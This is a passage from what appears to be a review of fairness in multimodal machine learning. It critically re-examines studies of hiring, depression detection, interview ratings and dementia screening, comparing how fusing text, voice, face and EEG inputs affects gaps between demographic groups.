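*Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later version of the testbed that adds text to the profiles. Swati, Roy and Ntoutsi used this version in *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment* (2024) to compare early and late fusion of three inputs: the table of CV features, a short biography and the face. Their late-fusion model averages three scores, one from each input.

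With unbiased scores, early fusion had the smallest error and late fusion had the smallest gaps by gender and ethnicity. With biased scores, early fusion had a smaller error and smaller gaps than late fusion. Swati and colleagues conclude that early fusion has more potential for hiring systems that need to be accurate and fair.

However, the targets in the biased experiments were the biased scores. Swati and colleagues themselves point out that the "ground truth" distributions differ between groups there. Consider a man and a woman with identical CVs, and suppose the bias subtracts $\delta$ from the woman's score. Their targets are $t$ and $t - \delta$. A fair model gives both the same score $s$, and its two errors add up to

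$$|t - s| + |t - \delta - s| \ge \delta.$$

If the penalty applies to every woman and half the applicants are women, a fair model has an average error of at least $\delta/2$ on the biased scores, while a model that reproduces the penalty exactly has an error of zero. Early fusion's low error on these scores is therefore not evidence that it is fair, and may partly reflect how well it learned the penalty.

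The smaller KL divergence is better evidence for early fusion, because it compares the groups' predictions without using the target. But the divergence also depends on how spread out the scores are, and late fusion squeezed them towards the average. If a model halves the gap between men and women in points but shrinks the spread to a third, the gap in standard deviations grows by half and the KL divergence more than doubles. The gap in standard deviations is what matters if an employer invites the highest-ranked applicants. Late fusion might do better if the employer uses the scores themselves, for example to set starting pay, because then the gap in points matters.

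The face branch helps explain why late fusion did poorly. FairCVdb generates merit without regard to gender or ethnicity, so a face carries no information about an applicant's merit. A model given only the face can do little better than predict a typical score, and with unbiased targets it gave nearly everyone between 0.39 and 0.44. With biased targets, its best prediction is the typical score for the applicant's group, so it learns to detect gender or ethnicity. Late fusion took a plain average, which gives this branch as much weight as any other. Early fusion can learn to give the face little weight when the scores are unbiased, but so could late fusion with learned weights. The experiment therefore compares learned weights with fixed ones as much as early fusion with late.

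A single input sometimes outperformed both early and late fusion. The CV table alone did so when the scores were biased by gender, and the biography alone did so when they were biased by ethnicity. A cleaner test of fusion would train both designs on FairCVdb's biased scores and measure their errors against its unbiased ones.

### Depression in video diaries

D-Vlog is a depression-detection dataset of 961 video diaries (vlogs) that 816 people posted on YouTube. It provides features of the sound and the face instead of the videos. Annotators labelled a vlog as depressed if the speaker's statements indicated suicidal thoughts or psychiatric medication, so the labels are not clinical diagnoses. They labelled 182 of the 322 vlogs by men (57%) and 373 of the 639 by women (58%) as depressed. Because these base rates are so similar, an accurate detector can also come close to statistical parity.

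*FairReFuse* (Cheong, Kalkan and Gunes, 2024) compares ways of combining sound and video on D-Vlog, DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, an extension of DAIC-WOZ. DAIC-WOZ contains the American depression interviews mentioned in earlier sections, in which an animated interviewer talks with each participant. Its labels come from the PHQ-8 questionnaire. The paper uses 185 of these interviews, about half of them with men. D-Vlog offers the better comparison, because some fairness ratios on the small DAIC-WOZ dataset exceed 280 and aren't useful for ranking the designs.

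Their own system, FairReFuse, first tries to remove the influence of sex from each branch. They treat sex as a confounder, something that affects both a person's voice or face and the representation that the branch learns. Instead of estimating the probability of depression directly from the input $x$, each branch estimates

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid X = x, R = g(x, s))\,P(s),$$

where $s$ runs over male and female, $R$ is the representation and $P(s)$ is the share of each sex in the training data. The aim is to average over both sexes instead of relying on the one that the input suggests. In practice, each branch stores the average representation of the men in the training data and that of the women, and mixes the two for each new person. The mixture depends partly on a learned comparison between the person's own features and each average. A woman's voice could therefore still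 pull the mixture towards the women's average, and some information about sex may survive.

The second part, the referee network, combines the branches' predictions. For each person $i$ and each branch, it also receives

$$M_i = \left|\,\hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \hat{y}_j\,\right|,$$

the difference between the person's prediction and the average prediction for the $k = 5$ people with the most similar inputs. A large difference suggests that the branch treats similar people differently. (The paper treats higher values as fairer, so its tables probably report one minus this quantity.) A single linear layer turns the predictions and the consistency scores into a final prediction, so FairReFuse uses late fusion.

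Cheong and colleagues compared FairReFuse with two simpler late-fusion models. One, an ensemble, uses the more confident branch's prediction. The other, stacking, trains a logistic regression on both branches' predictions. The baseline follows an earlier D-Vlog model that uses intermediate fusion, and none of the models uses early fusion.

### Which sex do the ratios favour?

To interpret a ratio of true positive rates, the reader needs to know which sex's rate is the numerator. The same group's earlier study, *Towards Gender Fairness for Mental Health Prediction* (Cheong, Kuzucu and colleagues, 2023), divides the minority's rate by the majority's, and men are the minority in D-Vlog. *FairReFuse* also describes values above 1 as favouring the minority, and describes its D-Vlog baseline, with a ratio of 1.23, as biased against women. The D-Vlog ratios are therefore almost certainly men's rates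 divided by women's. In DAIC-WOZ women are the minority, and *U-Fair*, by Cheong and colleagues, uses their rate as the numerator, so the same ratio can favour men in D-Vlog and women in DAIC-WOZ.

In the table below, precision is the share of flagged people who are depressed, and recall is the true positive rate. The column for healthy people is calculated from those two figures, assuming that 58% of the test vlogs are by depressed people, as in the whole dataset, and that both figures refer to the depressed group.

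| Model | Precision | Recall | Healthy people flagged | Equal opportunity, men/women | Statistical parity, men/women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.60 | 0.58 | 53% | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Video only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 64% | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| Baseline, intermediate fusion | 0.58 | 0.58 | 57% | 1.23 | 0.92 |
| Ensemble, late fusion | 0.59 | 0.83 | 79% | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| Stacking, late fusion | 0.59 | 0.85 | 81% | 0.98 | 1.33 |
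| FairReFuse, late fusion | 0.61 | 0.82 | 72% | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The sound model misses depressed men more often than depressed women. The video model and the baseline miss depressed women more often, while all three late-fusion models catch depressed men and women at nearly equal rates.

### Did the biases cancel?

The ensemble's ratio of 0.97 may be the result of opposite biases cancelling out. If men make up a third of the depressed people in the test set, as they do overall, the sound model detects about 46% of depressed men and 64% of depressed women, while the video model detects about 77% of the men and 55% of the women. Averaging the two models' rates gives 61% for men and 59% for women, a ratio of 1.04, so cancellation could produce a ratio close to 1.

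The other explanation is the ensemble's high recall. Flagging nearly everyone pushes the ratio towards 1, just as flagging every clip removed the gap in the TikTok classifier. If scores follow bell curves of equal spread in both sexes, lowering each model's threshold until its recall reaches 0.83 would move the ratio from 0.71 to 0.86 for sound, from 1.42 to 1.18 for video and from 1.23 to 1.10 for the baseline. All three would fall within the usual band of 0.80 to 1.20 without any change to how the models combine inputs.

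Chance could easily explain the remaining difference between 1.10 and 0.97. The standard test set has only 66 vlogs by men, of which about 37 would be by depressed men. Sampling error alone gives the ensemble's ratio a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. Cancellation may have contributed, but high recall and chance are enough to explain the result. Comparing the baseline and the ensemble at the same recall, on many more vlogs, would separate cancellation from these other explanations.

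The ensemble's equal treatment is also of little use if it can hardly tell depressed people from healthy ones. By the calculation above, it flags 83% of depressed people and 79% of healthy ones. Flagging everyone would give an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.73, higher than the ensemble's 0.69 and FairReFuse's 0.70.

Statistical parity reverses the ranking of the baseline and the simpler late-fusion models. The baseline scores 0.92, within the usual band, while the ensemble is at the band's upper limit and stacking is outside it. Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. Stacking's ratios of 0.98 on equal opportunity and 0.97 on equalised odds suggest nearly equal error rates, but it reportedly flags men a third more often than women, which is inconsistent with base rates of 57% and 58%. The sound model's F1 is listed as 0.63, but its precision of 0.60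 and recall of 0.58 give an F1 of 0.59.

The baseline was also unusually weak. In their 2023 study, Cheong and colleagues trained the same kind of intermediate-fusion model on D-Vlog and got a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.69 and an equal opportunity ratio of 1.09. That model would flag about 40% of healthy people, compared with 57% for the baseline. The ratio therefore differed by 0.14 (1.09 versus 1.23) between two studies that used the same fusion design. That difference is about half the change from the baseline to the ensemble.

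Debiasing the branches had a clearer effect than fusing them. In the sound branch, debiasing moved the equal opportunity ratio from 0.71 to 1.12 and raised precision to 0.68 and recall to 0.72. This branch alone would flag 72% of depressed people and 46% of healthy ones, which separates depressed from healthy people better than the complete FairReFuse system does. In the video branch, debiasing moved the ratio from 1.42 to 1.05. The intermediate-fusion model, which uses no late fusion, reached 1.11 with the same debiasing, also within the usual band.

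### A second look at D-Vlog

In his Utrecht University master's thesis, *Use your words*, Meyberg (2024) rebuilt the D-Vlog model and added transcripts. The design is careful in several ways. He trained each model with five random seeds, kept all vlogs from the same YouTube channel in one part of the data, and published his code. But he had to reconstruct the original model from its description, and he used the same training settings for nearly all his models, which may have suited some better than others. Only 827 of the vlogs were still available, so his new test set had 57 vlogs by men and 108 by women.

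He compared several ways of joining representations, all of them forms of intermediate fusion. The simplest places them side by side. Cross-attention uses the representation of one input to determine which parts of another the model emphasises. The choice of method had little effect on equal opportunity or on the balance of performance between the sexes. But cross-attention often pushed the ratio of false positive rates, which equal opportunity does not measure, outside the 0.80 to 1.20 band when the ratios for the separate inputs had been within it.

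Meyberg found no significant difference in performance or fairness between his best text-only, two-input and three-input models. His test set was so small that he could have missed a moderate difference.

Meyberg's replication also shows how much the gap depends on the data. The original D-Vlog model performed much better for men. Meyberg found a smaller advantage for men on the original split, and on his new split it shrank further and sometimes reversed. Even before any fusion, removing words about depression from the transcripts generally made the text models better for women relative to men.

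Cheong and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the bias against women came from another preparation step, which cuts each vlog to its first 596 seconds. This removes the end of 41% of women's vlogs but only 30% of men's. When Meyberg raised the limit to 900 seconds for the two-input model, its performance improved and the false positive rates became more equal, but equal opportunity got worse. Lost footage may therefore explain part of the problem, but restoring it didn't remove the bias.

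In *Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms*, Schmitz, Ahmed and Cao (2022) tested emotion recognition using sound, text and video, separately and in every combination. Text alone had the least bias and accounted for most of the models' performance. Adding sound or video brought limited gains and came with more bias. This fits the earlier observation that transcripts remove most of the obvious cues to a speaker's sex. It also suggests that developers should check whether they need another input before deciding how to fuse it.

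### The same words in a different voice

Some general-purpose AI models now take speech directly, so they receive the words and the speaker's voice in one signal. Older systems transcribed the speech first and passed only the text to a language model, so the language model didn't receive the voice. The newer models have no separate voice branch whose predictions researchers could examine, but researchers can keep the words fixed, change the voice and see whether the answer changes. This tests whether the model uses the voice, which a probe can't show.

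In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested three models by using voice cloning to produce the same words in six English accents, each in a male-sounding and a female-sounding voice. Across 2,880 responses, speakers with an Eastern European accent received less helpful answers, especially when the voice sounded female. The answers remained polite, so a test for rudeness alone would have missed the difference.

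The words were identical, so the voice must have caused the difference. The model may associate the accent with a kind of person and answer accordingly, or it may recognise fewer of the words correctly. The second explanation is plausible given the errors that speech recognisers make with some accents. Asking each model to transcribe the prompts would help to tell the two apart. If the transcripts were equally accurate for every voice but the answers still differed, recognition errors would be an unlikely cause.

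*Speak Your Mind* (2025) describes a test in which a model hears the beginning of a spoken passage and continues it. The test uses 149 prompts from a collection designed to reveal stereotypes and 150 neutral ones. One prompt begins with the speaker crying like a child, in either a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. The hypothesis is that the speaker's gender and voice quality affect the continuation once the model can produce coherent speech. Coherence matters because a model that rambles after every prompt could appear unbiased.

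Removing gender from the voice doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025), researchers made speakers' voices gender-ambiguous and checked the results with gender classifiers. All the models they tested still favoured male-oriented answers to stereotypical prompts. The researchers suspect the bias enters when the model encodes the speech, but it might also come from the wording of the prompts or from the language model itself. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) addresses this problem by separating gender in the voice from gender in the content.

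These experiments show that when one network processes both words and voice, the voice can influence its answers to identical words. They don't show that this kind of fusion is less fair than another. To test that, researchers would need to give the same language model a transcript in one condition and the original speech in the other, then compare the gaps between groups.

### What the comparisons jointly support

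The studies can't be combined into a ranking of the three designs because each made a different comparison. Swati and colleagues compared early with late fusion, *FairReFuse* compared intermediate with late, and Meyberg compared versions of intermediate fusion. The results also depend on the data and the measure. Late fusion had smaller gaps than early fusion on unbiased CVs but larger gaps on biased ones. On D-Vlog, the ensemble was fairer than the baseline when measured by equal opportunity but less fair when measured by statistical parity.

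There is stronger evidence that unfairness comes from the choice of inputs than from the stage at which a model joins them. On D-Vlog, the equal opportunity ratio differed more between sound alone and video alone than between any two fused models. In the CV, emotion and transcript studies, a single input was at least as fair as the fused models on at least one measure. Developers should therefore test each input alone first, then compare the fused models at the same recall and against labels that don't already contain the bias.

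## What have studies of interviews, mental health and cognitive decline found?

Few studies in these fields have measured the gap between groups for each input alone and then for the combination. The clearest example is a study of job interviews, in which adding voice and face to the words barely improved accuracy and made the results for men and women less equal. Most studies of mental health and cognitive decline tested only a single input or only the combination, so they show how large the gaps are but rarely whether combining inputs caused them.

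### Job interviews

In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) collected mock interviews from 733 people, mostly university students. Each person recorded answers to six questions for a general team-leader job. Trained research assistants, usually four per interview, watched the recordings and used two five-point scales to rate whether they would hire the person and how well the person would do the job. The label was the average of these ratings.

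The inputs were the words, the sound of the voice, and facial expressions and movements. Booth and colleagues kept all 262 men and chose 262 of the 465 women so that both groups had almost the same average rating. They trained random forests, which average the output of many decision trees, on each modality separately and on all the features joined in one list, a method called early fusion.

| Input | Gender, AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy gap, women minus men | Selection ratio |
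|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Face and movement | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Accuracy here is the correlation between the model's and the raters' rankings of the candidates, where 1 is perfect agreement. The selection ratio is the lower of the two genders' selection rates divided by the higher, assuming that an employer invites the top-scoring 10% of candidates.

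Adding the voice and face to the words raised accuracy by only 0.01, but it more than doubled the accuracy gap and lowered the selection ratio below 0.80, the threshold in the US "four-fifths rule" for hiring. The combination was still fairer than the face alone on both measures, so whether fusion amplified or reduced bias depends on which input a developer starts with.

More leakage also didn't mean a larger accuracy gap. Gender could be predicted almost perfectly from the voice, but the accuracy gap for the voice was half that for the face.

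Booth and colleagues explain the trade-off with two terms from psychological testing. A score is deficient if it misses part of what makes someone suitable for the job, and contaminated if it reflects something else. Adding a modality can make a score both less deficient and more contaminated. The face had an accuracy of 0.16, so including it added contamination and did little to reduce deficiency.

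These gaps are less certain than they look. Booth and colleagues repeated the training 100 times with different splits of the data, and the combined model was more accurate for women every time. But all 100 runs used the same 524 people, 262 of each gender. With that sample size, sampling error alone means the 95% range for the 0.09 gap is about −0.05 to 0.23.

The selection ratio has a similar problem, because only 52 people make up the top 10%. If an employer picked 52 of the 524 at random, the ratio would average 0.82 and fall below 0.80 in 47% of draws. The combined model's 0.76 is therefore not clearly worse than chance. The face model's 0.52 probably is worse, since random draws produce a ratio that low only about 3% of the time.

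Booth and colleagues also tried two remedies. One rescaled every feature separately for men and women, so that both had the same average. This reduced leakage through the voice from 0.99 to 0.69 but raised leakage through the words from 0.73 to 0.99. They attribute the increase to known differences in how men and women speak, but those differences had produced leakage of only 0.73 before the rescaling.

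The rescaling itself is a likelier cause. Suppose women use a certain word 0.2 times per interview on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and men 0.1 times, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Most people never use it. After separate rescaling, a count of zero becomes

$$\frac{0-0.2}{0.4} = -0.50 \text{ for women}, \qquad \frac{0-0.1}{0.3} = -0.33 \text{ for men},$$

so everyone who never says the word now carries a value that identifies their gender. US law has in any case banned adjusting test scores by group in hiring since 1991.

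The other remedy removed the features that best predicted gender, ten at a time, until a model could predict gender no better than chance. This brought the combined model's accuracy gap to 0.00 and its selection ratio to 0.87, while its accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.38. About 3,760 word features remained, along with eight voice features and essentially no face features, so the combined model was almost a words-only model. The actual words-only model did nearly as well, with an accuracy of 0.36 and a gap of 0.01.

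### How raters' bias becomes the label

A model trained on ratings learns to predict the raters' opinions. Suppose a person's true suitability is $t_i$, rater $j$ makes a personal error $e_{ij}$, and all raters shift women's scores by the same amount $\beta$. With $a_i = 1$ for a woman and 0 for a man, the average of $k$ ratings is

$$y_i = t_i + \beta a_i + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_{ij}.$$

Hiring more raters shrinks the last term but leaves $\beta$ untouched.

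Good agreement between raters doesn't rule out such a bias, and a shared bias can even improve agreement. Booth and colleagues report a reliability of 0.67, which is the share of the variance in the average ratings that comes from differences between candidates. Four raters would reach that figure if each rater's individual errors had twice the variance of true suitability, since $1/(1 + 2/4) = 0.67$. If all four also marked every woman down by one standard deviation of true suitability, and half the candidates were women, the variance between candidates would grow from 1 to 1.25 and reliability would rise to $1.25/1.75 = 0.71$.

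Matching the groups on their ratings doesn't solve this either. If the raters underrated women, the women in the matched sample are more suitable than the men with the same ratings. The fairness measures would then treat an equal outcome as ideal even though it is still unfair to women.

Ratings can also be noisier for one group. In classical test theory, noise in the label lowers the correlation a model can reach:

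$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R},$$

where $R$ is the reliability of the ratings. If the interview ratings had a reliability of 0.80 for women and 0.54 for men, a model that judged both equally well would show an accuracy gap of about 0.09, the figure for the combined model. Noisy labels can't explain the face model's gap of 0.15, because the ratings were the same for every modality and that gap is nearly as large as the model's whole accuracy. Perhaps the raters rewarded an expression such as a smile in women but not in men.

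Other interview research gives reasons to suspect that human raters introduce bias. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2023) cites mock interviews in which an automated system often rated men well above women on professional, social and communication skills. The researchers who ran the interviews suspected that gender stereotypes had influenced the human scores used for training. In *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (2019), demographic characteristics correlated little with the behaviour that interviews are supposed to measure, but still noticeably affected the models.

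Personality labels from self-report questionnaires measure how people see themselves, while those in most video datasets record the impression a person makes on strangers. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2021) examines one such dataset, First Impressions, and warns that developers use this kind of data in practical applications while ignoring the observers' biases. A model has to reproduce the observers' prejudices to predict first impressions accurately, but those prejudices become errors when an employer uses the predictions as a measure of character.

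*On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) attributes these impressions partly to the age, gender, ethnicity, expression and attractiveness that software recognised in each face. It also points to crowdsourcing, in which few people rate each video and each person rates only a few videos. Each rater's habits then carry more weight and are very hard to estimate. Knowing the raters' own age, gender and background would help to separate the raters' biases from real differences between the people in the videos.

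Emerson, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) found that ratings of speakers' confidence in 233 videos differed by the gender, race, accent and age that observers perceived. These differences alone don't prove bias, since some groups may really have sounded less confident, perhaps because they were speaking a second language. Corrections that equalise the groups improved the results for all four attributes, but using them means assuming that the differences should not exist.

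A model can reproduce a rating bias only if its inputs reveal the group, as the synthetic CVs showed. Yan and colleagues (2020) used this idea in work on personality that *FairSSL* (2025) describes as adversarial bias mitigation. Adversarial training penalises a model if a second network can recover the protected attribute from the model's representation. The biased ratings stay in the training data, but the model is less able to identify the group they disadvantage. *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (2026) adds that unobserved characteristics can mislead a model just as recorded ones can, so removing gender and ethnicity alone may not be enough.

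An outsider can also test a finished system without seeing its code. *Behind the Screens* (2025) proposes altering an applicant's video, voice and words to change their apparent gender, ethnicity or age, then comparing the scores. A change in score shows that the system responds to the altered features, but not whether the original rating was right. The editing may also change more than the intended attribute.

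### Depression in EEG recordings

Depression studies usually rely on a diagnosis or a questionnaire rather than a stranger's impression. The EEG study by Kwok and colleagues, whose results on the Rest dataset appeared earlier, also covers two smaller datasets, Mumtaz and MODMA. Each ratio in the table is women's rate divided by men's, and the ranges cover the models before any correction (three for Mumtaz and MODMA, two for Rest).

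| Dataset | Men depressed | Women depressed | Ratio of depression rates | Ratio of shares flagged | Ratio of true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumtaz | 17 of 37 | 13 of 21 | 1.35 | 1.05 to 1.32 | 1.00 to 1.03 |
| MODMA | 13 of 33 | 11 of 20 | 1.40 | 1.26 to 1.60 | 0.90 to 1.16 |
| Rest | 12 of 47 | 34 of 74 | 1.80 | 1.69 to 1.86 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

Results on Mumtaz and MODMA were much like those on Rest. True positive rates were similar for women and men, and the models flagged more women. False alarm rates differed much more, with reported women-to-men ratios from 0.47 to infinity (infinite when a model flagged no healthy men), but Mumtaz has only eight healthy women and MODMA nine.

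Kwok and colleagues then applied five remedies:

- Data augmentation blends existing recordings into artificial ones until there are as many women as men.
- Massaging changes some labels so that depression is equally common in both genders.
- Reweighing gives more weight in training to combinations of gender and diagnosis that are rarer than expected.
- Regularisation penalises the model during training for unequal error rates.
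- Reject option classification changes uncertain predictions for the minority gender.

None worked consistently. Eight pairings of a model with a dataset gave 40 results, and only one had all four fairness ratios inside the usual range of 0.80 to 1.20. That result came from regularising a model called GTSAN on the Mumtaz dataset, which lowered the model's accuracy from 0.778 to 0.721.

This failure is partly due to the use of statistical parity as a target. Even a perfect detector would miss it on all three datasets, because depression rates differ so much between women and men. Without that measure, the number of successes rises from one to seven. Forcing parity can also make other results worse. With the 1DCNN-LSTM model on MODMA, massaging moved the ratio of shares flagged from 1.60 to exactly 1.00, but the ratio of true positive rates fell from 1.16 to 0.73, so the model missed depressed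 women far more often than depressed men. Accuracy fell from 0.956 to 0.832.

The uncorrected models' F1 scores on MODMA, 0.90 to 0.98, are high enough to call for caution. In *TRI-DEP*, Nurfidausi, Mancini and Torroni (2025) used 38 people from the same dataset and kept each person entirely in either the training or the test set. Their best EEG model had an F1 of only 0.45. They warn that many EEG studies cut recordings into short pieces and may put pieces from the same person in both sets. Kwok and colleagues used splits from the datasets' owners. If the same people appear in both sets of those splits, the fairness ratios partly describe how well the models recognise individual men and women.

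*TRI-DEP* also suggests that EEG matters little once other inputs are available. The F1 was 0.81 with speech alone, 0.78 with automatic transcripts alone and 0.86 after adding EEG to both. The best late-fusion weights were 60% for the words, 35% for the speech and 5% for the EEG. A gender gap in that detector would therefore come almost entirely from speech and words, but Nurfidausi and colleagues did not compare men and women. MODMA's speech data include only seven depressed women, so missing one would lower the true positive rate for women by 14 percentage points.

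### Mental health in remote interviews

*Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* (Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues, 2023) compares more modalities and attributes than the other studies here. The researchers interviewed 73 native English speakers aged 18 to 65 by video call. Clinicians diagnosed 51 with a current or recent mental health condition, and the other 22 were controls.

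The inputs were facial expressions, the sound of the voice, the emotions expressed in the words, a representation of the whole transcript from the language model LLaMA-65B, and heart rate estimated from tiny changes in skin colour in the video. Each input had its own classifier, and late fusion combined the classifiers' votes, weighting them either equally or in proportion to their confidence.

Fairness was the ratio between the worst-treated and best-treated groups. For the share flagged, this is a version of statistical parity. For error rates, Jiang and colleagues used the equalised odds ratio,

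$$\text{EOR} = \min\left(\frac{\min_g \text{TPR}_g}{\max_g \text{TPR}_g},\ \frac{\min_g \text{FPR}_g}{\max_g \text{FPR}_g}\right),$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and $g$ runs over the groups. Because the formula keeps only the worse of the two ratios, one group without any false alarms is enough to bring it close to 0.

No modality was the fairest across race, gender, education and age. Across all the classifiers, performance was better for men than for women, for people aged 40 and over than for younger people, and for white people than for Black and Asian people. It was also better for people with 16 or fewer years of education, except with the classifier that used the emotions in people's words, which did better for the more educated. The LLaMA classifier was reasonably fair, except that it did worse for people who weren't white.

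Combining the inputs by equal vote gave one of the most accurate classifiers but not one of the fairest. Weighting each vote by its confidence, with the same inputs and classifiers, improved both fairness ratios and lowered F1 only slightly. Choosing a separate cut-off for each group raised the equalised odds ratio further but lowered F1 by an average of 0.06.

Most of these differences are statistically significant, but the tests compare results from 100 repeated splits of the same 73 people. They show how stable the results are for those people, not whether they would hold for others. With 22 controls divided among several groups, one or two false alarms can change a ratio greatly. Race had the lowest fairness ratios, which may be partly because it has three groups and gender has two. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest tends to fall by chance as groups are added.

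### Cognitive decline

Speech can reveal early dementia because people who have it may pause more, use simpler sentences or lose track of what they were saying. Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice of Equity*, tested two models on recordings of up to 30 seconds from 2,058 speakers of English, Spanish or Mandarin. The models had to tell apart healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease.

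One model, SpeechCARE-AGF, has a branch for the sound and another for the transcript. Each branch scores the three diagnoses, giving $o_A$ and $o_L$, and the model combines the scores as

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(\alpha_A o_A + \alpha_L o_L).$$

This is late fusion, but a small network uses both branches' representations to set the weights $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_L$ for each recording. The sound of a voice can therefore change how much the model relies on the words, which a plain average would not allow. The other model, Whisper-LWF-LoRA, is closer to intermediate fusion because it adapts a large speech recogniser and mixes the representations from its encoder, which processes the audio, and its decoder, which produces the text.

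The table gives the true positive rate averaged over the three diagnoses, where guessing would score 33%.

| Group | SpeechCARE-AGF | Whisper-LWF-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Men | 57.2% | 60.4% |
| Over 80 | 46.2% | 46.5% |
| English speakers | 57.0% | 62.3% |
| Spanish speakers | 44.5% | 47.9% |
| Graduate education | 45.8% | 43.8% |

For younger people, the rate was about 77% to 83%, so age made a far larger difference than gender. Much of the problem was in detecting mild impairment. SpeechCARE-AGF recognised only 12% of the people over 80 who had it, although detection would be most useful at this early stage.

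The two models had similar gaps despite their different designs, which suggests that the data or the disease affects the gaps more than the fusion method does. Haghbin and colleagues don't report gaps for the sound or the words alone, so it is unclear whether combining them helped or harmed older people.

Mu, Bibars and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults*, analysed video chats with 39 socially isolated people over 75. They used the face, heart rate, voice and words to predict eight labels, including cognitive test results, loneliness-related measures and well-being. They combined the predictions from different inputs by voting or averaging (late fusion). For each label, they measured the gaps by sex, age, education and clinical diagnosis only in the most accurate model.

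| Label | Inputs of the best model | Equalised odds ratio, sex | Ratio of shares flagged, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very mild dementia | Voice, words and demographics | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | Voice, words and demographics | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Social network | Words | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Negative emotions | Voice | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Social satisfaction | Face, heart rate and demographics | 0.25 | 0.49 |

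All of these equalised odds ratios are far from fair. The best and worst of the five are both combined models, but each predicts something different, so the table can't show the effect of fusion. Mu and colleagues also gave every combined model the person's age, sex and years of education, so a change in the gap could come from those variables rather than the added recording.

Small numbers probably explain some of the extreme values. The sample had only ten men. Even if 39 people were split into equal groups, a model that flagged half of them at random would usually flag a larger share of one group than another. The ratio of the lowest share to the highest would average about 0.79 with two groups and about 0.64 with three. Education, the attribute with the largest disparities, had three groups in this study.

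The gap by diagnosis needs careful interpretation. Sixteen of the 22 people with mild cognitive impairment had a rating of very mild dementia, compared with 3 of the 17 others. A perfect detector of that rating would therefore flag 73% of the first group and 18% of the second, a ratio of 0.24. Moving that ratio closer to 1 would make the detector less accurate.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group raised the fairness ratios but could sharply lower F1. For well-being, the equalised odds ratio by age reached a perfect 1.00, but F1 fell to 0, meaning the model made no correct positive predictions. For mild cognitive impairment, the fairness ratios rose to at least 0.9, but F1 fell to between 0.03 and 0.08.

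### Illness, data or labels?

The studies offer some ways to tell whether a gap comes from real differences in how groups show illness, from unequal data or from biased labels.

If unequal data cause a gap, changing only the data or their weights should reduce it. Haghbin and colleagues applied reweighing, one of the five remedies in the EEG study, to SpeechCARE-AGF. Its true positive rate for people over 80 rose from 46.2% to 59.4% without any new recordings, so the illness itself can't account for the whole age gap. The same kind of correction raised the rate from 57.7% to 72.0% for women but only from 57.2% to 62.1% for men, which widened the gender gap from 0.5 to 9.9 percentage points.

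The gap between English and Spanish speakers has at least three possible causes in the data:

- Over 90% of the Spanish recordings came from people reading sentences aloud, which reveals less about memory and planning than describing a picture does.
- The speech recogniser got about 35% of Spanish words wrong, compared with 13% of English words.
- Only about 17.5% of the speakers used Spanish.

When Haghbin and colleagues replaced the multilingual text model with one trained only on Spanish, the true positive rate for Spanish speakers rose from 44.5% to 53.3%, so a good part of the gap came from the multilingual model. The Mandarin data are more extreme because every Mandarin speaker had mild cognitive impairment. Both models learned to give that diagnosis to nearly anyone who spoke Mandarin, which produced a true positive rate near 100% without relying on signs of illness.

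The education gap may partly reflect an age gap, because education was missing for 35% of the speakers and Haghbin and colleagues estimated it from age, gender and language. Errors in those estimates would put speakers in the wrong education group in ways that depend on those three attributes.

Recruitment can also create a false link between gender and diagnosis. In Mumtaz, 62% of the women were depressed, far more than in any general population. Among the older adults in the video chats, eight of the ten men had mild cognitive impairment, compared with 14 of the 29 women. A model that uses these proportions is learning a pattern produced by recruitment.

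Evidence that groups really differ in how they show illness is weaker. The best candidate is a gender difference in depressed people's voices, which Cameron and colleagues found only in their Chinese data, but it may come from differences in data collection. Recording men and women with the same equipment, questions and diagnostic procedure in both countries would help show whether the difference is real.

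Researchers also don't always know which groups to compare. *Mitigating the bias of heterogeneous human behavior in affective computing* describes a method that looks for distinct patterns of behaviour in the data without using gender or race. These patterns could show that people express the same condition in different ways, even when the differences don't match a recorded attribute.

Errors in the labels are the hardest cause of gaps between groups to rule out, because a model can't correct a mistake that its test labels share. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which clinicians diagnosed African Americans with psychotic disorders disproportionately often, even in structured interviews. Questionnaires don't rely on a clinician's judgement, but they tend to identify more people than clinicians do, and groups may differ in how openly they answer. A useful check would compare the gaps under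 both kinds of label, using the same inputs and model. Jiang and colleagues collected both kinds but analysed the models' fairness only for the clinical diagnoses.

### Where adding a modality changed the gap

Only the interview study and the remote mental health study compared single inputs with combined inputs for the same people and the same label. The emotion results of Schmitz and colleagues agree with the first row below. The vlog results in *FairReFuse* varied depending on the measure.

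| Study | Comparison | Before | After | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
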